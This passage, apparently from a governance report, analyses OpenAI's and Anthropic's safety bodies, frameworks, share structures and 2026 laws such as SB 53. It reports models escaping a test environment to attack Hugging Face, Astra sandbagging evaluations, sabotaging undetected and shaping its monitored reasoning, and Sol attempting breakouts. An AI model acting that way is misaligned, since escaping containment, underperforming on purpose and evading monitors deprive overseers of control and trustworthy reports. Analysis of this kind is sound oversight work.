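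The nonprofit also has a financial interest. It owned 26% of the company after the reorganisation and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the committee towards speed. The rule against considering shareholders' interests is meant to prevent that, but outsiders cannot check whether a director considered them.

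California and Delaware also required OpenAI to appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. The company must also publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had done neither. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. One more independent director would not change who holds the majority, but would give Kolter a colleague whose only duty was to the nonprofit.

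### What the committee has done with its power

At the Musk trial on 12 May 2026, Kolter recalled two occasions when the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had delayed models in many other cases. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

This is the best public evidence that a safety body at OpenAI affects what its executives do. Kolter has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was under oath, and the two formal requests are specific enough for other witnesses to contradict. His testimony does not show how much the committee asked for. Executives had little reason to resist if it wanted another week to finish a test, but if it wanted a model held back for months while a rival launched, their compliance would be much stronger evidence that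 the approval right restrains them. Executives may also not have pushed back because the committee requested only delays that it expected the company to accept.

The committee can object only to problems it knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It then said the committee would oversee the investigation, but the public still does not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff dedicated to helping them. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

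The nonprofit could correct a shortage of staff without the chief executive's permission. The California agreement requires the company to lend the nonprofit whatever people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors have either not asked for more or not insisted.

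### Did OpenAI follow its own rule on Astra?

OpenAI's first Critical model tested the framework's strictest rule, which requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". The April 2025 text did not contain such a standard. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable.

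The model was GPT-6 Astra. On the night before it published OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI took these steps in 2026:

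| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Promised to revise the framework. |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run, which was for future versions of Astra. |
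| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. |
| 3 September | Released Astra. |

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it does not require them to appear in a particular place or be approved by anyone outside the company. By the time OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it had described the new controls, including isolated test environments, model encryption and monitoring that could interrupt dangerous activity. If the duty to halt began with that declaration, OpenAI had already met the condition for continuing.

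That reading gives OpenAI an incentive to delay the declaration. OpenAI suspected on 7 August that Astra was Critical, and from then on stopped only some of the work. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, but it does not clearly require a full halt. A cautious company would have stopped all the work once it seriously suspected that the model was Critical. OpenAI's partial pause was consistent with the wording, though less strict than a reader of the rule would probably have expected.

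Not For Private Gain makes the stronger criticism that OpenAI improvised its safeguards instead of taking them from a standard it had already written. For High models, the framework includes an appendix of required security controls, so "a Critical standard" most naturally means a similar list. OpenAI did not add one before releasing Astra. It had said only that it expected to make the update, so failing to do so was not a breach. Writing a standard in advance is meant to settle it before anyone knows which product it will delay, but by August the people defining adequate protection had a nearly finished model waiting for release.

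OpenAI left the rule's text alone but made its practical requirements stricter, so this was not a rule change in the ordinary sense. The public record does not show an override either, since that would require evidence that the advisory group or the committee objected. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September mention neither body, and OpenAI did not invoke the marginal-risk clause in them. On the available evidence, OpenAI complied with the rule, but it defined the rule's most important term while the rule already applied. An executive who can define a rule's terms in this way rarely needs to override anyone.

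The rule still seems to have caused OpenAI delays and extra expense. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company attributed the slower development to the framework's requirements. In its announcement of 18 August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring needed computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. But the framework was not the only reason for the delays and expense. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which had also brought public scrutiny, and it might have tightened security that summer without any written rule.

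Test results on whether Astra's safeguards were good enough are mixed. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, with production safeguards off, OpenAI tempted the models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

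However, monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts became a less reliable safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what appeared in this reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found that without such instructions Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Under the framework, the chief executive had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and the announcements do not say what his advisers recommended.

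OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company showed restraint under commercial pressure. But the delay would be evidence of a safety body's power only if the advisory group or the committee had asked for it against the executives' wishes, and OpenAI has not shown who made the decision.

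### The promised rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework, though Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on the day of the August announcement that the work was already under way. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company was still "working on a framework" for the documents it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a certain kind of advanced training run. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to deployment.

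OpenAI's announced plans are mostly technical. It wants the framework to cover monitoring, security and the model's behaviour throughout training, whereas the 2025 version concentrates on release. A written safety case could also discourage overrides if the advisory group had to approve it, or if OpenAI published it with the group's objections. OpenAI has not promised either. The August announcement proposed no change to how the chief executive appoints the group.

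The framework in force is out of date about OpenAI's governance. It does not mention that the nonprofit and the company now have separate boards, or that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that the thresholds would allow. Employees who consult it to find out who can stop a launch will read about the advisory group's role in detail but will not learn of the committee's strongest power.

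### The people who write the warnings

Both safety bodies rely on staff to test models and report bad news. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff. The company's head of safety systems had announced his departure in July, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team that month. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The 2023 framework gave the team a defined role, including the monthly report to the board. The decision rules in the 2025 version do not mention the team, so OpenAI could dissolve or rearrange it without breaking those rules.

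If experienced testers leave and nobody replaces them, the advisory group and the committee might approve more models because fewer warnings reach them. OpenAI promises in the framework that any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation and that it will investigate, but someone has to notice the problem first. Any decline in testing would show first in the reports that staff write for the advisory group, which the framework does not require OpenAI to publish in full.

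## Anthropic: a trust that can be outvoted and a safety policy that can be rewritten

Seven people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic but would in time choose most of its directors. Stockholders kept a way to change the trust without its members' consent. Anthropic's board can also rewrite the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It did so in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause development alone if necessary. In November the company sold shares to the public on terms that gave the founders a majority of the general shareholder vote.

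### What the trustees can do

The trust has places for five people with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, that lets these trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic argued that ordinary company law pushes directors towards profit, because they answer only to stockholders. The trustees were meant to be stockholders who would also hold directors to account for the company's effect on everyone else. Anthropic expected them to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure its leaders had an incentive to test new models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market.

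Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and those in office choose their successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement, which the three designed as the company's outside lawyers. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new members but do not need their agreement. Anthropic's chief executive therefore cannot decide alone not to renew a critic's term, as OpenAI's can with his advisory group, though he can try to persuade the other trustees not to renew it.

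The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also warn the trustees before certain major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). The warning gives the trustees time to act but no right to approve or reject the action.

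Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares. The trustees' clearest way to stop a launch is therefore through the directors, whom they would have to persuade or replace. New directors could order a halt or dismiss the chief executive, which is a more serious threat than a veto but takes longer to carry out.

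Early critics worried about a clause in the trust's rules that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough, go to court to enforce the trust. This is probably an ordinary feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trustees break the trust's rules. But those rules require the trustees to make sure Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, so a stockholder could at least argue that trustees who ignored profit altogether had broken them.

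### A majority that arrived late

The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time passed or money raised by Anthropic, and the third was due within four years. Fundraising brought the third step forward to November 2024, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), an analysis of the company's charter.

By then the trust had lost two members. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, had resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical online essay from 2024, show that the trust had only three members for a time and that critics were already asking why it had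 not replaced the two who left.

The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust. By loops's count, the trust's directors first held all four on 14 April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees had been entitled to elect a majority for about 17 months by then. The majority lasted about five weeks, until Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May.

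The trustees still had not filled his seat in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him. On other questions, the vacancy gave the deciding vote to the person the trust was supposed to check, without anyone having to override the trustees.

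### The stockholders' failsafe

Anthropic built an override provision into the trust from the start. Morley and his co-authors list three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust became entitled to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew. Morley and his co-authors call this third route a "failsafe" that protects stockholders. Anthropic defended the provision by saying that the trust was an experiment and that experiments like it rarely work on the first attempt.

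The provision lets stockholders change the trust's powers or abolish it, but not reverse an individual decision. Either step would be much more drastic than reversing a decision, and harder to take quietly. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticised OpenAI's directors, and his co-author Reiter defend giving investors an override.

For a while nobody outside the company knew how large the supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in 2024. It calls the vote needed to change the trust's rights the "Transfer Approval Threshold". One test applied until November 2025, a year after the trust became entitled to its majority, and another applied after that. One way to pass the earlier test required "a majority of the Voting Common Stock then-outstanding", among other conditions.

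Founders and employees usually hold a start-up's common stock, while outside investors hold preferred stock. At Anthropic, the common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, to the board. Investors who wanted to weaken the trust by that route would therefore have needed help from the founders' side of the company. Stein-Perlman could not tell which investors could have supplied the remaining votes, because only some preferred shares carried votes. After looking further into the shareholdings, he tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable.

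The charter also required the consent of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so at least two of the three elected by the trust would have had to vote to weaken it. On a board of seven, it means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. The rule protected the trust strongly once the trustees had filled their seats, but only weakly before then.

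The trustees' own rules were in a trust agreement, separate from the charter, that Anthropic kept private for three years. Stein-Perlman feared that this agreement might let stockholders do what the charter prevented. In autumn 2026, the blogger loops read an amended charter and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. The blogger presumed that the failsafe was in the trust agreement. Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October, among 33 exhibits to its prospectus, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

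### The founders' share

Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Selling shares to the public would have left the founders with little say. In September 2026 the company asked shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would let its seven founders together control most shareholder votes, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported.

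Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
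| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

The founders' share carries "an aggregate number of votes that equals 50.1% of the total voting power" on matters that go to stockholders generally and in the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Issuing more shares cannot dilute it. Under the rules for the trust, the trustees "generally" have the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

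Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders also own about 240 million ordinary Class A shares each. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. Those figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Their ordinary shares add about five percentage points or more to the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1% after they do. Founders may also keep the votes on shares they give away, since Rijo found that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares.

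A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four of them can control it. If they cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes. A founder can lose their place in the group by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story. The Class F share expires if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

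### Who could overrule the trust now

The founders' 50.1% does not let them choose or dismiss the trust's four directors. The trust could replace those four with people who shared its concerns, and they could then dismiss Dario Amodei by four votes to three. The founders could not bring him back through an ordinary shareholder vote. This is a stronger legal position than OpenAI's old board had, because the trust could reappoint its directors, and the chief executive's allies could not take over their seats by negotiating only with the directors.

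The founders could respond by changing the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". The prospectus cover gives employees a vote only on certain limited matters, which is consistent with that reading but less specific. Popular AI's summary describes those matters as specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders must win over their own staff to override the trust.

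The listing therefore appears to have changed who benefits from the failsafe. In 2023 the lawyers presented it as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees. Public investors now hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot pass anything without the founders. If changing the trust hypothetically took 75% of that vote, the founders would need half of the Class A votes, while the public investors would fall short even if they all agreed. The founders did not yet have their majority when Gioino reported in June 2026 on a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto". Investors still have influence, but the executives whom the trust checks are now best placed to overrule it.

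Anthropic's employees might not side with the trust. OpenAI's staff, with their own shares at stake, forced out the directors who had dismissed Altman. Anthropic's employees could face a similar choice if the trust's directors dismissed a popular founder or stopped a profitable product. Their Class E shares have no financial value, but many employees also own stock that has financial value. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, so anyone who resigned in protest and went to a rival would no longer have a vote.

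A formal vote could still give the trust some protection. The founders would have to explain to several thousand people, many of whom joined because of Anthropic's promises about safety, why they wanted to weaken a body the company had advertised as a safeguard. Some employees would probably tell journalists. Employees would also have time to hear the trustees' side, whereas OpenAI's staff did not get their directors' side in November 2023. The size of the required majority matters too, since a popular chief executive could win over half the voting staff much more easily than three-quarters.

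Some investors also have influence that does not depend on votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares, but both supply computing power and finance. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the November sale, which halved the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from it. The chip company Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to pay for it and bought about $1 billion of stock. A director who voted for a long pause would have to consider whether Anthropic could still meet its targets and pay its suppliers.

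### Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy assigns models to safety levels based on what they can do, and higher levels require stronger security and protection against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back release if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, and to wait until they were. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

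Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Jared Kaplan, another of the seven founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The two must share their decision with the board and the trust before they act on it. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes in consultation with the trust. Neither the safeguard decisions nor the policy changes need the trustees' approval. OpenAI's chief executive can change his company's framework with less formality.

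Anthropic had previously adjusted the policy close to a launch. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its third safety level to a model, Claude Opus 4, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. There is a fair case for the change, because few companies can stop a skilled employee who already has access. But the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic needed to meet it, and because Anthropic changed the rule, it didn't have to override anyone.

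The February 2026 revision was much larger. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest measures in the second group. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals.

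Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. The company had hoped its policy would encourage governments and rivals to adopt similar limits, but governments had moved slowly. It also argued that no single company could meet some of the highest security requirements without government help, and that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

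These are serious arguments, and a pause that only hands the lead to a more reckless company could make the world less safe. Critics answer that a promise to stop matters most when rivals keep going, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. The narrower commitment also depends on Anthropic's own judgments of who is ahead and how large the risk is. Even before the revision, other critics had complained that the company never explained how it would decide to stop.

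The 2024 version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. This resembled OpenAI's marginal-risk clause. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to explain why it was doing less than it had promised for a particular model. By removing the general promise, the company accepted bad publicity once instead of having to explain itself each time it used the exception. That would appeal to a business that expects the same conflict to recur, even if its leaders sincerely believe the old promise was a mistake.

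The prospectus suggests that Anthropic expects the conflict to return. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will not slow its most advanced work on its own, although it will accept outside evaluators inside the company. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Investors who bought shares on that understanding would have reason to object if the board later chose a long unilateral pause.

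Because the policy required the board to consult the trust, the trustees should have had a chance to comment before the February revision. Any advice they gave has not become public, and no objection from them is known. They may have agreed with the company's reasoning, won changes to an earlier draft or decided that resistance was pointless. The trust's directors could not have outvoted the others, since by loops's count they did not become a majority until April. Laws that penalise companies for breaking their published frameworks do little to restrain a company that amends its framework first, because its conduct may then comply with the new version.

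### Is the trust powerless?

There is no known case of anyone formally overriding the trust, or of the trust removing a director or making Anthropic abandon a plan its executives wanted. Both sides of the debate about the trust's power therefore rely mostly on what the rules allow.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. On this view, the trust might improve the board a little, but trustees who used their power against the stockholders' wishes would soon lose it, and they might never try because they expected this.

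Defenders replied that the trust has real power despite its legal and political limits. The trustees elect a majority of the board even if the executives dislike their choices, and anyone who wants to stop them needs time to assemble the necessary votes. The trust's directors remain in office during that time, and they could dismiss the chief executive, halt a launch or tell the public what was happening before the vote. Even a successful override might therefore come too late to prevent the decision that provoked it.

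The defenders are right about the legal position, and "powerless" is too strong a word given the board seats. But the seats help only if the trustees choose directors who will resist the executives when necessary, and there is little evidence of that in their record. Besides Narasimhan, the directors loops attributes to the trust in October were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. All three have run or helped to run large organisations and may be able to withstand pressure, but none is known mainly for work on the dangers of AI.

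The trust has changed in a similar direction. Of the first five trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, the chief executive of a global health charity, remains. In late October, the others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, as the planned share sale was putting more pressure on the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters more for judging a technical warning than for choosing directors, because trustees without specialist knowledge would depend heavily on the company's own researchers.

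Independence may give the trustees more influence than their votes do. Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced Bernanke's appointment, and stressed that the trustees hold no equity. A trustee can therefore resign and explain why without losing a fortune, which most of OpenAI's employees could not do in 2023. Anthropic has used Bernanke's name to reassure the public, so its reputation would suffer badly if he left in protest. The trustees can also criticise the company without resigning, since Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with their commentary.

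Anthropic sometimes gives up business out of caution. According to the Reuters story, it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking skills, and told investors it had chosen not to build image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety. Nothing public connects either choice to the trust. The founders may have wanted to make both choices anyway, in which case the choices are evidence of the founders' intentions rather than of the trust's power to restrain them.

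On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who could say no when profit and the mission conflict. On paper, the trust's directors can, if there are enough of them. The trustees could have strengthened their position at any time after May by appointing a replacement for Kreps, which needed no consent from the founders, employees or investors. In late October, there was also a vacant seat among the trustees.

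## Laws that penalise companies for departing from their own safety frameworks

AI companies' first safety frameworks were voluntary promises, and a company that broke one risked little besides damage to its reputation. In January 2026 a California law, SB 53, took effect, and the state can now seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The European Union and New York have adopted related rules, and AI companies made further promises to the White House in September 2026. None of these directly forbids a chief executive from overruling a safety body.

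### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires each of these companies to publish and comply with a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The company must also describe how it reviews safety assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and which "internal governance practices" ensure staff follow the framework.

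SB 53 leaves the content of those governance practices to the company, so it penalises an override only where the company has promised not to make one. Suppose a chief executive goes ahead with a launch despite the safety committee's objection. The company has broken the law if its framework requires the committee's consent, but has complied if the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, as OpenAI's does.

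Companies can also change their frameworks. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. This makes the change visible, but an executive could apparently loosen a threshold, launch the model and explain the change afterwards.

A company does not have to reveal that its safety advisers objected. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

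Employees may expose more than these reports do. Staff who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and the law bars the company from retaliating. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has followed its framework. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. OpenAI's old board learned of alleged bypasses through screenshots and private conversations, and might have learned of them sooner through a channel like this.

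### The price of a violation

Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, compares this with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A fairer comparison is with the revenue a company would lose by delaying a launch, because it keeps that revenue if it breaks the framework. Gallagher gives Anthropic's revenue as nearly $20 billion a year. If a month's delay cost Anthropic 5% of that month's revenue (an invented share), it would lose about $83 million, the equivalent of 83 maximum fines. Breaking the framework could bring more than one fine, because the act does not define whether each day, model or missing safeguard counts as a separate violation.

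The company pays the fine, so an executive who decides to depart from the framework bears almost none of it personally. A lawsuit could hurt the executive more, because the attorney general can demand internal documents and question people under oath, and a court finding that the company broke its safety promises would embarrass whoever made the decision.

### Europe, New York and the White House

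The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its requirements for the release decision go further than SB 53's. Signatories must assign responsibility for the most serious risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. METR's (2025) template framework for companies gives that decision its own heading. Signatories must also send the regulator a report that justifies the decision and describes how they made it, though the public may see only a summary. A chief executive can still overrule the safety advisers, but the company must then explain in writing why the risk is acceptable, and the regulator can question that explanation.

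The penalties are also much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, far more than the $83 million the delay in the example would cost. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But departing from the code does not automatically break the act, because a company can try to show that it complied in another way.

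New York's RAISE Act came closest to forbidding some overrides. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, is close to California's law and requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them.

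The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls it a "self-regulatory safety framework". Its commitments cover audits and internal controls, and companies were beginning to adopt it in early October. If companies have to record their safety teams' objections and show them to an outside auditor, someone outside the company will at least know when an executive overrides them. Otherwise, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company followed its procedure even if that procedure lets the chief executive ignore everyone.

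| Source of the rule | Does it forbid an override? | Must the company disclose one? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the company's framework does | No, but staff can report violations and serious dangers | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code and AI Act | No, but the company must find the risk acceptable | Partly, through its report to the regulator | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
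| RAISE Act, as amended | Only if the company's framework does | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | No | Depends on how companies carry out the audit and control commitments | None |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The framework requires such models to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put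 these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous". In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the company wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber skill occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction). A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. So far as is known, nobody overrode the advisers, and the dispute is about whether they and the company together misapplied the text.

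The wording of OpenAI's framework supports the critics. In the relevant table, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique from April 2025, had already given the same interpretation of the rule as the Midas Project later did, although it hedged with the word "probably". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also found the wording clear.

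OpenAI has a better defence in a different passage of the framework, which lists a model's inability to act autonomously as one of the grounds for concluding that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. But OpenAI is expected to show this with tests of long-range autonomy, and it admitted in the system card that it had no robust ones. The evidence it published was mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks, but US government testers found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on these safeguards.

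OpenAI therefore probably broke the framework as written, even if it sincerely meant something else. SB 53 makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but not for a failure to comply. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known.

California has acted against OpenAI over other events. In September, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information from the company during a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the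 Wild West* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal claim about harm to a community. It does not depend on what a company promised, so it could in principle succeed even against a developer that had fully followed its framework.

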